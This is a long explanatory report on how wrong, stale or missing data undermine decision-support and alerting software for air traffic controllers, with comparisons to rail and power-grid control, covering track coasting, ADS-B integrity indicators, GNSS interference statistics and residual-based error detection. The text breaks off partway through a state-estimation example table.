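# Bad and missing data in automated decision support for air traffic and other safety-critical controllers

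## What do decision-support tools do for controllers, and what data do they need?

A decision-support tool is software that predicts, warns or recommends while a person makes the decision. Air traffic controllers, rail controllers and power grid operators (all called controllers here) use such tools to help them direct hazardous processes from a console. They rarely see the aircraft, trains or power lines themselves, so they rely on data, and the tools work from much the same data. If those data are wrong, stale or missing, the advice may be wrong too, and the controller may have little else to check it against.

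An air traffic controller's central task is separation, which means keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart. NATS, the company that controls most of the United Kingdom's controlled airspace, divides that airspace into sectors, and a controller or small team directs every aircraft in each one. NATS trainees learn to keep any two aircraft either at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) apart horizontally or at least 1,000 feet apart vertically (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, 2026). They also learn to give instructions that would keep the aircraft apart even if no further instruction followed. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each would close a 5-nautical-mile gap in about 19 seconds.

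The required distance between aircraft depends partly on the quality of the controller's surveillance data. *Section 5. Radar Separation*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requires 5 miles for most traffic between airports and 10 miles at or above roughly 60,000 feet. It allows 3 miles only in mapped areas where, among other conditions, the sensors are giving reliable targets.

Controllers get their information from several sources. Radar measures where an aircraft is, and the aircraft's transponder replies to the radar with an identity code and an altitude. Many aircraft also broadcast their own position, usually calculated from satellite navigation. The airline's flight plan, filed before departure, gives the aircraft type, callsign, speed and intended route. Wind data comes from forecasts. Pilots provide the rest by voice, including whether they have understood an instruction.

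### Three kinds of tool

The tools differ most in how far ahead they predict. Conflict alert covers the shortest period, warning a controller when two aircraft are about to come closer than the minimum separation or already have. Guidelines from EUROCONTROL (2017), the European air traffic organisation, give warning times of up to two minutes. The software projects each aircraft's estimated position, speed and altitude forward and compares the result with thresholds that engineers tune for each volume of airspace. It is rule-based, meaning that people wrote the conditions for an alert. When it misses a conflict, very little time remains for anyone else to notice, although airliners carry a separate collision-avoidance system.

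EUROCONTROL classes conflict alert as a safety net, there only to catch what the controller has missed, rather than as a decision-support tool. Its model policy excludes the alert from calculations of how much traffic a sector can take. It reserves the term "decision-support tool" for software that helps a controller handle more traffic and may change how the controller works. Losing such a tool is more serious because the sector may have taken on extra traffic in reliance on it. Both kinds of software use the same data and leave the action to a person.

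Planning aids help controllers look tens of minutes ahead. The American one, the En Route Decision Support Tool, uses each flight's current plan, forecast winds, the performance of the aircraft type and radar data to calculate each aircraft's expected path and flag pairs whose paths come too close. Under the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, a controller can also test a change, such as a new altitude or a more direct route, as a "trial plan" before giving it to the pilot. A *Final Project Report* from SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, describes similar aids. One covers the next 20 to 30 minutes for the controller who plans a sector's traffic, and another covers the next 5 to 10 minutes for the controller who handles it from moment to moment.

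Carvell and colleagues, several of whom work at NATS, write that current tools identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths but don't suggest what to do about them. Research has gone further than daily practice. The SESAR engineers included help with resolving conflicts, and even a function to resolve some of them without the controller's active involvement. In current practice, according to Carvell and colleagues, the controller still thinks of the change and the software at most checks it. A wrong check can still do harm, because the FAA tells controllers to make every effort to grant a pilot's request if the trial plan shows no alert, unless the change is likely to cause trouble in another sector.

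Flow tools serve traffic managers, who balance the number of flights against the capacity of airspace and airports rather than separating individual aircraft. Traffic managers use these tools to plan hours or more ahead. The FAA's new SMART tool, for instance, uses predictive AI and 200 data streams to plan hours, days and even weeks ahead, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. An error in a flow tool mostly causes delays and wastes fuel, but it could also affect safety indirectly by sending a sector more aircraft than its controllers can comfortably handle.

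Learned models, which get their behaviour from past data instead of written rules, are used mainly in flow tools. Conflict alert runs on rules, and the American planning aid calculates paths from aircraft performance figures, winds and flight plans. Learned methods for separating aircraft are still being researched. Even the two experimental agents that Carvell and colleagues tested on NATS's trainee exercises were a decision tree and a search procedure.

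### From the filed plan to the pilot

Before an airliner leaves Los Angeles for Paris via southern England, the airline sends a flight plan to EUROCONTROL's central computer, which checks it against set parameters. The computer passes the plan to NATS about four hours before the aircraft reaches UK domestic airspace. Errors can first enter at this stage, because a plan can pass every check and still contain an ambiguous place name or describe a route the crew will not end up flying.

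NATS then has to convert each plan, because its flight data processor is older than the message format that EUROCONTROL uses. A separate program does this and extracts the UK portion of the route. The conversion can lose or misread data that was correct on arrival.

As the aircraft approaches, radars and receivers pick it up. Each measurement is slightly inaccurate, and tracking software combines them into a track, which is a running estimate of the aircraft's position and motion. A radar can miss the aircraft or pick up a reflection, a transponder can send the wrong altitude, and the tracking software can split one aircraft into two tracks. If measurements stop arriving, the software may extrapolate the track for a while, which engineers call coasting. During coasting, the symbol keeps moving across the screen even though no sensor is measuring the aircraft.

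The system also has to match each track with its flight plan, normally through the transponder's identity code. A wrong match attaches one flight's callsign and planned route to another flight's position.

Planning aids use wind forecasts to predict where aircraft will be, and an error in the forecast causes a position error that grows with time. If the forecast is wrong by a steady 10 knots along the route, the predicted position is off by a third of a mile after two minutes, which hardly matters against a minimum separation of 5 miles. After 20 minutes it is off by 3.3 miles, which matters where routes cross. Two aircraft on the same course drift together, so the predicted gap between them stays about right. Conflict alert avoids the problem because it projects the motion that sensors have just measured. The FAA tells controllers to keep using their planning aids when forecast winds are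 missing, "with appropriate recognition" that the results may be affected, but controllers have to judge how much allowance to make.

Predictions can also be wrong when the plan in the software differs from the clearances the pilot has received. If a controller clears an aircraft to a new altitude by voice and does not type it in, the software keeps predicting from the old one. A note in *Section 1. ERAM*, an unofficial copy of the FAA's rules, explains that the plan the American tool uses for its predictions may also include clearances that nobody has yet given to the pilot.

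Finally, the alert or prediction reaches the controller, who chooses an action, speaks to the pilot, listens to the read-back and watches whether the aircraft complies. An alert may fail to appear because someone has switched alerts off for that flight or airspace, as EUROCONTROL permits for formation flights and exercise areas. The controller may misread an alert, or the pilot may mishear the instruction. The controller then enters the new clearance, which becomes input for the next prediction, so a typing error feeds into that prediction.

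Rail and power control, much like air traffic control, use software to turn measurements into information for a controller. A rail controller has a timetable instead of flight plans, and detectors along the line that register whether a train occupies a section. Software predicts which trains will need the same junction at the same time and may suggest an order for them, while separate interlocking equipment prevents anyone from setting conflicting routes. A grid operator receives measurements of voltage, power flow and switch positions from substations. A program called a state estimator fits these to a model of the network to produce a single best estimate of its state, much as tracking software turns radar returns into a track. Other programs then test what would happen if a line or a generator failed. If the model shows a line in service that is actually out, those tests simulate the wrong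 network. Grid operators have an advantage in detecting false readings, which are often inconsistent with nearby measurements because the laws of electricity relate them to one another.

### Stopping, warning and failing silently

A tool may respond to an error by stopping. Engineers call this a fail-safe stop when the program is designed to produce no output because it cannot establish that the output is correct. On 28 August 2023, NATS's conversion program and its backup both shut themselves down in less than 20 seconds because they could not process a flight plan. NATS reports that the stop kept incorrect data away from controllers and that no safety incidents followed. But staff had to enter flight plans by hand, and only about three-quarters of the day's planned flights operated.

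A tool may instead keep running and show that something is wrong. Near airports, the FAA's displays can combine data from several sensors into one symbol for each aircraft, and the basic minimum separation is then 3 miles. If the letters ISR appear beside an aircraft, the FAA requires 5 miles. If TRK appears, controllers must take steps to establish separation that does not depend on radar. These labels show controllers roughly how much worse the data have become and which response is required.

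In a silent failure, the tool keeps running and shows nothing unusual. For example, EUROCONTROL notes that conflict alert can generate alerts only for aircraft whose transponders report altitude. A controller can enter a missing altitude by hand, but if nobody does, no alert appears, and the screen looks the same as it would if there were no conflict. EUROCONTROL requires a notice on the controller's screen when conflict alert is unavailable, but this does not help when the tool is running normally on a wrong altitude, because the software has detected no fault. Controllers then have no reason to switch to the fallback, the reduced or manual way of working used when a tool stops.

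### Why "a human decides" does not settle the question

People reviewing a tool's recommendation can catch an error only by comparing the recommendation with other information. Developers often answer safety concerns by pointing to the person in charge. "The machine never makes a decision," says Phillip Buckendorf, whose company is building SMART, in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, and controllers do still separate the aircraft. Several people also review SMART's recommendations. Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, describes a recommendation going from specialists in Washington to a command center in Virginia and then to local managers, who decide whether to act on it.

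Suppose, for illustration, that bad data make a tool wrong once in 1,000 cases, and that a person with separate information catches 99 of every 100 errors. One error then gets through in every 100,000 cases. If the person's screen uses the same bad data, they may catch almost none of the errors, and the rate returns to about one in 1,000. Adding a second and third reviewer with the same screen would change it very little.

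Conflict alert is meant to provide a second opinion, but it can be wrong because of the same bad data that misleads the controller. EUROCONTROL describes it as independent alerting logic, and a controller's lapses of attention do not affect it. However, it takes its positions from surveillance processing, which normally feeds the controller's display as well. EUROCONTROL also records that when conflict alert was introduced, most displays showed raw radar data supplemented by computer-generated symbols, whereas the norm now is computer-generated symbols alone. Controllers have probably lost a check as a result, since they could once see when a raw return and its symbol were in different places.

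Procedures can require controllers to rely more heavily on a tool. Under the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014), an older edition of its rules, controllers using the conflict probe over the ocean had to assume that its separation calculations were accurate, and could override it only in listed situations. In the same edition, the FAA warned that the results might be misleading if the underlying data were out of date. Each instruction is reasonable alone, and the software is probably better than a person at this arithmetic over the ocean. But together the instructions made controllers responsible for keeping the inputs current while giving them little freedom to question the output.

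Controllers can still detect faults by checking the automated advice against a pilot's position report, a second radar or their memory of the clearance they gave. They may miss these faults if they follow the advice without checking, a tendency known as automation bias. The FAA protects one such check by prohibiting controllers from using the planning tool's predicted position in place of the radar track, or its predicted altitude in place of the altitude the aircraft reports.

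## How do the data go wrong or go missing?

Gaps are the easiest data faults to notice, and false values that fit everything around them are the hardest. In August 2024, on a radar controller's screen near a conflict zone, two aircraft at the edge of the airspace disappeared and the others jumped back to earlier positions for about five seconds. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control organisations, reports the engineers' first assessment that someone had interfered with the satellite navigation signals that three of the centre's five radars used to keep time. Data for the two missing aircraft were absent, and data for the others were late. Controllers could see both faults because the picture changed suddenly. If every position had been a few seconds late all day, the symbols would have moved smoothly and nothing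 would have looked wrong.

Out-of-range values are also fairly easy to catch, because software can reject them with a simple rule. Interference can set an aircraft's clock to the wrong time or date, which the aircraft then stamps on its messages. According to CANSO, a ground system that detects the mismatch may cut the text-message link between controller and pilot. It may also discard the automatic position reports that controllers use over the ocean, and the aircraft then needs more space around it. The check catches the wrong data, but the controller is then missing that data and has more work to do by voice.

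Ambiguous data can reasonably be read in more than one way. In 2023, NATS's software stopped when it processed a flight plan containing a waypoint name shared by two places. A disappearing aircraft symbol can also be ambiguous. *Impact of UAVs Equipped with ADS-B on the Civil Aviation Monitoring System* (2023) describes ground systems that track aircraft using the positions they broadcast through ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast). When an aircraft's messages repeatedly fail to arrive, these systems delete its track and treat it as having left the airspace, although it may still be there and its messages may have been lost.

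Contradictory data at least show that something is wrong, though not which source to believe. In December 2024 the crew of Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 told the controller at Grozny that they had lost GPS. As the controller guided the aircraft towards the airport, their radio exchange revealed that the pilot's display and the controller's gave different altitudes. (A missile hit the aircraft soon afterwards, and 38 people died when it crashed.)

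A biased value can look normal by itself. For example, an aircraft keeps moving while its equipment measures, processes and transmits its position. US regulations, in eCFR's *§ 91.227 Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*, allow up to 0.6 seconds of delay that the aircraft does not correct for, which is about 150 metres at 480 knots. An aircraft with a longer uncorrected delay appears consistently further behind its true position, but its speed and direction still look right. *A study of uncompensated latency in ADS-B reports* (2020) looked for this error in recordings from the FAA's tracking system at Chicago. Because the error is not visible in a single report, the study first had to build a reference track for each aircraft from the system's own tracking data.

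Deliberately forged data can be harder still to recognise, because the forger can choose values that look right. ADS-B messages carry no proof of who sent them, so nothing in the radio link distinguishes a message about an invented aircraft from a genuine one, according to *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016). The controller might see an aircraft that does not exist, or a real one in the wrong place. A phantom aircraft is not necessarily a forgery, however, since *On Demand Data Analysis and Filtering for Inaccurate Flight Trajectories* (2014) found "ghost" flights in ordinary records of European traffic. It concluded that analysts must remove them before they can make meaningful use of the records.

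### ADS-B quality indicators

Aircraft send several numbers with their ADS-B positions to indicate how far a controller's software can rely on them. eCFR gives these definitions and limits:

| Indicator | What it describes | US limit |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation Accuracy Category for Position (NACp) | How accurate the position is | Under 0.05 nautical miles (93 metres) |
| Navigation Integrity Category (NIC) | A radius around the reported position that should contain the aircraft | Under 0.2 nautical miles (370 metres) |
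| Source Integrity Level (SIL) | The probability that the aircraft is outside the NIC radius | At most 1 in 10 million per flight hour or per sample |
| System Design Assurance (SDA) | The probability that a malfunction on board causes the aircraft to send false or misleading information | At most 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |

Accuracy concerns ordinary error, which engineers usually state as a radius that contains the true position 95% of the time, while integrity concerns rare large errors. NIC and SIL have to be read together. An aircraft that just meets both limits should have no more than a 1 in 10 million chance of being over 370 metres from its reported position. Aircraft send NIC as a code from 0 to 11. According to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, 11 means a radius of 7.5 metres or less and 0 means an uncertainty of more than 20 nautical miles. EASA treats 7 as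 the boundary between good and bad.

Even a correct warning can arrive late. US rules allow an aircraft up to 12 seconds to broadcast a change in its navigation integrity category (NIC). In that time, an airliner at 480 knots travels 1.6 nautical miles.

A more serious weakness is that the indicators are reliable only if the satellite signals are genuine. A receiver estimates its own error largely from how well the signals agree. Jamming drowns out the signals, so the receiver loses its position or calculates a poor one, and NIC usually falls. Researchers use this drop to detect interference. *Wide-Area GNSS Interference Monitoring with CYGNSS GNSS-R Delay-Doppler Noise Floor Observations* (2026), for example, treats a NIC of 6 or less from several aircraft at the same moment as a sign of interference.

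Spoofing replaces the genuine signals with counterfeit ones. If the counterfeits agree with one another, the receiver can calculate a false position with a small error radius. The aircraft then broadcasts both as if they were correct. None of the four indicators measures the chance that someone outside the aircraft is transmitting false signals. CANSO adds that ADS-B takes its position only from satellite navigation, so the aircraft does not broadcast the correct position even if another navigation system on board has it.

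Park, Lee and Son (2026), in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, measured how often the indicators stay high when a position is wrong. They used 607 million ADS-B reports from a crowdsourced network of receivers in Northeast Asia, dated December 2025 to February 2026. They first flagged reports that implied a speed above 650 metres per second, more than twice an airliner's speed. They then fitted a smooth curve through neighbouring reports from the same aircraft, and counted a flagged report as wrong only if it was unusually far from both this curve and the report just before it.

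For 34 days of that period, an official notice warned pilots of unreliable GPS in South Korea's Incheon region. During those days, 54,309 reports failed the speed test, but about 93% of them fit the aircraft's track, so the fault was probably in the receivers' clocks rather than the positions. The program confirmed 3,065 wrong positions. NIC and NACp were still in the acceptable range for more than 99% of these, so software that relied on those indicators would have accepted nearly all of them.

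The 3,065 wrong positions amount to only about 14 per million reports, compared with 0.3 per million in the four weeks before the notice took effect, but they came from 1,228 of the 6,402 aircraft in the data, or 19%. On 5 January 2026, only six of the 14 aircraft crossing the same area sent wrong positions, which Park and colleagues suggest may reflect differences in the aircraft's equipment.

The 99% figure covers only positions that jumped. It leaves out aircraft that lost satellite navigation and stopped sending positions, so it does not mean that the indicators miss 99% of all interference. It also leaves out false positions that drifted away slowly, because they would have passed the speed test. The notice is only a rough guide to when interference occurred. Still, the result fits what one would expect of spoofing, and it means that where spoofing is common, a high NIC is weak evidence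 that a position is right.

Spoofing can also change where the aircraft goes. In April 2024, in the region that supplied CANSO's cases, a departing aircraft turned right instead of left, towards high ground and inbound traffic, and controllers had to turn it away. When an aircraft follows a false position, its broadcast may show it on its planned route while it is somewhere else. Radar can reveal the difference if its timing does not depend on the same satellite signals.

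### How common is satellite navigation interference?

The figures with the clearest denominator come from IATA, the airlines' trade association. Its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) counts losses of GPS signal in data that aircraft record automatically, so it does not depend on pilots filing reports. Among airlines in its data-sharing programme, there were 30.9 losses per 1,000 flights in 2022, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The programme has more than 300 operators worldwide, but it processed only 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025, fewer than the 38.7 million that airlines flew in 2025 alone. One flight can also lose the signal several times, so fewer than 57 in every 1,000 flights may have been affected in 2025.

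This series measures lost signals, and IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing for it. For now, most spoofing figures are counts of reports. In its summary of safety in 2025, IATA (2026) states that reports of spoofing rose 193% from 2023 to 2025 and reports of jamming rose 67%, but it does not give the number of flights for comparison. The recorded rate of GPS loss rose 43% over the same period. Report counts and the rate of GPS loss are not equivalent measures, but some of the growth in reports could come from more flights or from crews becoming more willing to report.

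RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), relaying an article in Aviation Week, attributes to EASA a count of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. It also repeats a belief that the true number is 50 times the reported one, or about 300,000. It gives no method for the multiplier, so the estimate is best read as a sign that most incidents go unreported.

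Regional interference rates can be far above the worldwide average. Sweden, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland told ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, that interference affected about 122,600 flights in their region between January and April 2025. Charter 97's *Nearly 123,000 Flights In Northern Europe Have Experienced Navigation Problems* (2025), which relays the Swedish broadcaster SVT, gives the April figure as 27.4% of flights, or almost 43,000. In some areas the share was above 42%. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* calls all these flights "disrupted", although a flight can encounter interference without diverting or changing course.

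In BTA's *Around 40% of Civil Flights in Europe Operate in Areas with Jammed*, the EU's defence commissioner gives an even larger figure, saying that about 40% of civil flights in Europe operate in zones affected by jamming and spoofing. This figure measures only exposure and doesn't show how many of those aircraft received bad data.

A region next to a conflict zone recorded 2,653 reports of interference in 2024, according to CANSO, of which 799 concerned spoofing. In 513 cases controllers had to give the crew headings to fly because the aircraft could not navigate by itself. Fifty aircraft strayed from their clearances, nine of them vertically. In one of those nine cases, in June 2024, an aircraft cruising at 37,000 feet received a ground-proximity warning and began to climb without clearance while another was coming the other way at 38,000 feet. The first aircraft climbed 400 feet before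 returning, and the two lost the required 1,000 feet of separation. The controllers noticed early because the altitude reports still worked. CANSO does not give the total number of flights in the region, so the risk per flight cannot be calculated from these counts.

EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will persist for the foreseeable future. It also mentions work on a future ADS-B message in which aircraft would report interference directly, which the present indicators do not do.

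### Missing by chance and missing for a reason

Some missing data hardly matter. Aircraft broadcast ADS-B positions about twice a second, and some messages are always lost because they collide with others or the signal fades. *Impact of UAVs Equipped with ADS-B on the Civil Aviation Monitoring System* gives the requirement near airports as a 95% chance of receiving a new position within 3 seconds. If each message were lost independently, a receiver could lose 60% of them and still meet it, since the chance of losing all six messages in 3 seconds would be 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Extrapolation covers such short gaps well.

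Jamming can remove the positions of many aircraft at once, for as long as they are in range and often for longer. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases. An airliner at 480 knots covers 240 nautical miles in 30 minutes, so its position may still be missing when it reaches a controller whose own airspace has no interference.

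Statisticians call data "missing completely at random" when the chance of losing a value has nothing to do with the value or with anything else of interest. Suppose 10,000 flights cross a region and 1,000 of them meet interference. One in five of those 1,000 strays from its clearance, compared with one in 50 of the rest, so 380 flights stray in total, or 3.8%. If 900 records are lost at random, the remaining 9,100 will still show a rate of about 3.8%. But if all 900 lost records belong to flights that met interference, the remaining 9,100 include only about 200 that strayed, and the rate appears to be 2.2%.

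A prediction built on the second set of records would be more than 40% too low. Collecting records of ten times as many flights would not help, because the same kind of flight would still be missing. The prediction would be worst during interference, when a controller most needs it, because the true rate is then 20%, about nine times the rate estimated from the records.

An analyst can correct for the missing flights if the records show which flights met interference. The 100 affected flights still on record strayed at the same rate of one in five, so the analyst can give each of them more weight. Statisticians call this case "missing at random" because the losses are random once the analyst has allowed for interference. The correction fails if the flights that strayed furthest were also the most likely to go missing. The remaining flights then strayed less than the group they represent,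 and the remaining records can't show how much less. This case is called "missing not at random", and correcting it takes outside evidence, such as radar recordings of the missing flights.

Air traffic data probably often go missing because of conditions that also change how aircraft fly. Heavy traffic puts more transmitters on the same radio channel, so more messages collide. In a storm, pilots ask to go around the clouds, and a controller redirecting a dozen aircraft has little time to type each new route into the system. Interference removes position data and cuts text-message links, and it leaves more crews needing headings by voice. In each case, past behaviour is a poor guide for filling the gap, because the tool loses data just as aircraft stop behaving in the usual way.

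The incident reports that authorities use to study interference have the same problem. CANSO notes that whether a crew files a report sometimes depends on how severe the effects were. EASA guidance now lets airlines leave out jamming that had no effect on safety, because the volume of reports had become a burden and ADS-B data show the trend more completely. EASA still wants a report of every spoofing event. The guidance is sensible, but a fall in jamming reports may now mean only that airlines have stopped reporting harmless jamming, and the share of reports that describe a dangerous effect will rise even if jamming is no more dangerous than before.

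## What does conventional software do with bad input, and why can its own checks miss it?

Conventional software follows rules that people wrote, so its response to a bad value depends on what the designers foresaw. It can stop, discard the value, replace it with an old or default one, use it in calculations anyway, or withhold a warning. A stop is the hardest of these to overlook, although controllers may not be the first to notice it.

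When NATS's conversion program stopped on 28 August 2023, flight-plan staff and engineers received alerts immediately. The engineers told the senior controller on duty 51 minutes later. Controllers could keep working in the meantime because NATS always stores the next four hours of flight plans, and the data on aircraft already in the air were still reliable. A program can therefore stop without changing much on a controller's screen at first.

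The program could have stayed in service if it had discarded the one plan it could not process. NATS had deliberately left out any rule for doing so, because the aircraft would still arrive and controllers would need its details. The program's log did not identify the plan, so staff could not remove it and handle it manually. According to Airport Technology, NATS has since added filters that exclude plans with the same fault. The program can then keep processing the other plans, but someone has to enter the excluded one by hand.

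EUROCONTROL's (2009) guidance for engineers describes a typical conflict-alert system, which may reject any track whose quality is too low. The system checks aircraft in pairs and needs an acceptable track for both, so rejecting one aircraft's track prevents alerts for every pair that includes it. The controller may still see that aircraft on the screen, and the required status notice need not change, because it covers the alert system as a whole.

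A wrong default value can cause too many alerts or too few. Between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet, approved aircraft may fly 1,000 feet apart vertically, while others need 2,000 feet. If the software has no record of an aircraft's approval, it typically treats the aircraft as unapproved and applies the larger distance. If the aircraft is actually approved, this produces needless alerts, which controllers will notice.

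A missing altitude is harder to replace. If the software made no assumption about height, the aircraft could appear to conflict with traffic at every level. Some systems therefore assume that the aircraft is flying low when its speed and transponder code suggest this. If it is at 20,000 feet, the software compares it with the wrong traffic, and the controller gets no alert about other aircraft near it.

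Old values cause similar problems. NATS's stored flight plans began to go out of date as soon as the updates stopped, because airlines and crews kept changing their flights. A stored plan looks the same whether or not the airline has since changed it. NATS knew its plans were ageing and restricted traffic in steps, but operators cannot take such precautions when a tool reuses an old value without warning.

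Software can also calculate correctly from a wrong value. Suppose an aircraft climbs through 30,000 feet at 2,000 feet per minute towards the path of another at 33,000 feet, and the vertical alert threshold is 800 feet. If the aircraft keeps climbing, the gap will shrink to 800 feet in 66 seconds. But the controller has cleared it only to 32,000 feet and entered that altitude. Some conflict-alert systems use this entry, predict that the aircraft will level off 1,000 feet below the other, and give no alert.

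That prediction is usually right, and it prevents a needless alert. But if the pilot misheard the clearance as 34,000 feet, the aircraft will pass 32,000 feet only six seconds before the gap falls to 800 feet. Until then, the controller sees a climbing aircraft with the intended altitude beside it. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that using cleared altitudes reduces the warning time when an aircraft flies through its assigned level.

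Finally, software may withhold a warning because the situation resembles a known data fault. For example, when tracking software splits one aircraft into two tracks, the two seem dangerously close. EUROCONTROL's example system can suppress the alert if one track appears within about a mile of another, their transponder codes are the same or similar, and one track is not well established. Two real aircraft could in principle meet these conditions if interference garbled one of the codes. The controller would then see two symbols close together but get no alert.

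### How far off can a coasting track be?

Coasting software usually assumes that the aircraft keeps its last known speed and direction. Bolt Flight's *Lost Track Tool*, a short online explainer, gives the typical limit on coasting as three missed updates, or about 15 to 30 seconds. Three updates would take longer with a slower radar.

Take an aircraft flying at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles per minute, under a radar that updates every 12 seconds. It covers 1.6 miles between updates, so after three missed updates the software has moved its symbol forward 4.8 miles. If the aircraft turned 30 degrees just after the last detection, it has also flown 4.8 miles, but in another direction. The distance between the symbol and the aircraft is then:

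2 × 4.8 × sin(15°) ≈ 2.5 miles

The 2.5-mile error is half the 5-mile minimum separation. Another aircraft 6 miles from the symbol could be only 3.5 miles from the real aircraft. Each further missed update would add about 0.8 miles to the error.

The error in this example is a little too large, because no airliner turns instantly. At a bank angle of 25 degrees, an aircraft at this speed needs about 28 seconds to turn through 30 degrees, which reduces the error after 36 seconds to about 1.5 miles. If the aircraft flies straight on, coasting causes no error. Coasting therefore works best in steady flight, when the controller has the least need for it.

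Controllers can allow for the uncertainty if they know a track is coasting. *Lost Track Tool*, an article on controllers' displays, describes a track changing to coasting mode when the expected radar return does not arrive. If the gap lasts too long, the display marks the aircraft as lost and normally shows its callsign and last observed position.

*Coast Indicator*, part of the FIXM standard for exchanging flight data, defines a marker showing that radar has unexpectedly failed to detect an aircraft it was tracking. Software that ignores this marker, such as a planning tool, will treat an extrapolated position as a measured one.

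The software can also coast a track along the aircraft's planned route instead of in a straight line. The FAA normally requires this method when controllers coast a track deliberately, according to an unofficial copy of its rule titled *5-13-8. CONTROLLER INITIATED COAST TRACKS*. The method handles planned turns well, but if the controller reroutes the aircraft without amending the stored route, the symbol will follow the old route.

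### How does tracking software test a new measurement?

Tracking software has to decide whether each new measurement belongs to an aircraft's track. To do this, its tracking filter predicts where the aircraft should be and compares the prediction with the measurement. The difference is called the residual. If the residual is much larger than normal errors would explain, the filter rejects the measurement.

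"Normal" depends on the expected spread of the errors, which engineers usually express as a standard deviation. About two-thirds of errors fall within one standard deviation if they follow the usual bell curve. Suppose the spread is 0.2 miles for the prediction and 0.1 miles for the measurement, along one direction. If the two errors are independent, the spread of the residual is:

√(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.22 miles

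Filters commonly reject any measurement more than three standard deviations from the prediction, which here is about 0.67 miles. Only about one good measurement in 370 would fall outside that limit. A false position 2 miles from the prediction is almost nine standard deviations away, so the filter rejects it and continues the track along its predicted path until the next measurement.

Now suppose the reported position drifts sideways by 0.05 miles at every update. This adds a false sideways speed of 15 knots, which could easily pass for the effect of a crosswind. With the spreads above, the filter moves its estimate 80% of the way from the prediction to each measurement, so most of the error becomes part of the next prediction. The drift therefore adds only about 0.06 miles to each residual, less than a tenth of the rejection limit.

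After 40 updates, or eight minutes, the track is 2 miles from the aircraft. The filter would have rejected an error this large if it had arrived all at once. In 40 updates of good data, random errors alone give about a 10% chance of at least one rejection, and the drift raises this only to about 14%. Even a rejection would not reveal the drift, because the filter would normally accept the next measurement.

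A stricter limit would hardly help. At two standard deviations, or 0.45 miles, the filter would reject about one good measurement in 22, and the drift would still be far too small to stand out. Averaging the residuals over time could expose the drift, since random errors tend to cancel and a steady bias does not. But the average would need about 115 updates, or 23 minutes, to stand out by three standard deviations, and by then the track would be almost 6 miles off. Many filters also estimate speed, and these would treat the drift as real sideways movement, so the average residual would return to about zero.

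A second sensor would show the problem much sooner. Suppose a radar also measures the aircraft's position, with a standard deviation of 0.1 miles, and the false drift affects only the position the aircraft broadcasts. Without the drift, the difference between the two positions has a standard deviation of about 0.14 miles, so a limit of three standard deviations is 0.42 miles. The drift passes this limit at the ninth update, in less than two minutes. The comparison works because the radar measurement does not follow the false position, whereas the filter's prediction does.

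### What happens when the software looks in the wrong place?

A residual test can also reject good data when the prediction is wrong. ICAO's *A Case Analysis of Maneuvering Aircraft Track Missing* (2023), a paper China presented to a working group, describes a landing aircraft that disappeared from the controllers' system near Chengdu for about 38 seconds.

The radar predicted where each aircraft would be on its next sweep and searched for a reply in a window around that point. Sharp turns are hard to predict from past positions, so the radar also used the direction of travel that the aircraft reported. During the turn, the aircraft reported an angle of about 219 degrees, above the valid maximum of 180. Under the technical rules, the radar's software replaced this with 180 degrees, or due south. The radar then searched too far south and missed the aircraft, while the controllers' display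 showed a false extrapolated track continuing in the same direction.

Recovery was slow because the radar had already sent the transponder a command to ignore general calls. That command took 18 seconds to expire. The radar then took 8 seconds to start a new track, and the controllers' system took another 12. Two other radars had received similarly impossible angles, which suggested that the problem was in the aircraft's data rather than in one radar.

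The Chinese engineers calculated that the radar would have kept tracking the aircraft if it had ignored the reported direction. At that distance, its window allowed for sideways speeds of up to 275 knots, and the aircraft's was 208. The extra data was intended to make tracking more reliable, but it caused the radar to lose track of the aircraft. The software had also replaced an impossible value, which it could have rejected, with a possible but wrong one.

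A wider window would tolerate more prediction errors but also admit more false returns. If the window is too narrow, the software may start a second track from the measurements it could not match. EUROCONTROL gives this as the cause of split tracks, which can trigger false conflict alerts. Some systems suppress these alerts, but suppressing them can hide a real conflict.

### The same weakness in power grids

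A grid's state estimator checks many measurements against one another at once, which catches errors that a single track would not reveal. In simplified form, the relationship between the measurements and the state of the grid is:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of measurements, x is the unknown state of the grid, and e is the measurement error. H is a table of numbers, calculated from the network's layout and the properties of its lines, that gives the readings each state should produce. There are more measurements than unknowns, so the program looks for the state that best fits the measurements. It normally uses least squares, which minimises the sum of squared residuals and gives more weight to more accurate meters.

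The program then calculates the readings that its estimate x̂ implies, Hx̂, and subtracts them from the actual readings, z. The differences, z − Hx̂, are called residuals. If their combined size exceeds a threshold, the program treats at least one measurement as bad. Engineers set the threshold according to how often they will accept a false alarm from good data. That choice does not by itself determine how often the test will miss an error.

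A small example shows how the test can fail. Three meters measure the same power flow, which is really 100 megawatts. The meters are equally accurate, so the least-squares estimate is the average of their readings. In the last row, engineers have added a fourth meter that works correctly.

| Readings (megawatts) | Estimate | Residuals | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130, 100, 100 | 110 | +20, −10, −10 | An error, and the faulty meter has the largest residual |
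| 130, 130, 100 | 120 | +10, +10, −20 | An error, but the correct meter has the largest residual |
| 130, 130, 130 | 130 | 0, 0, 0 | No error |
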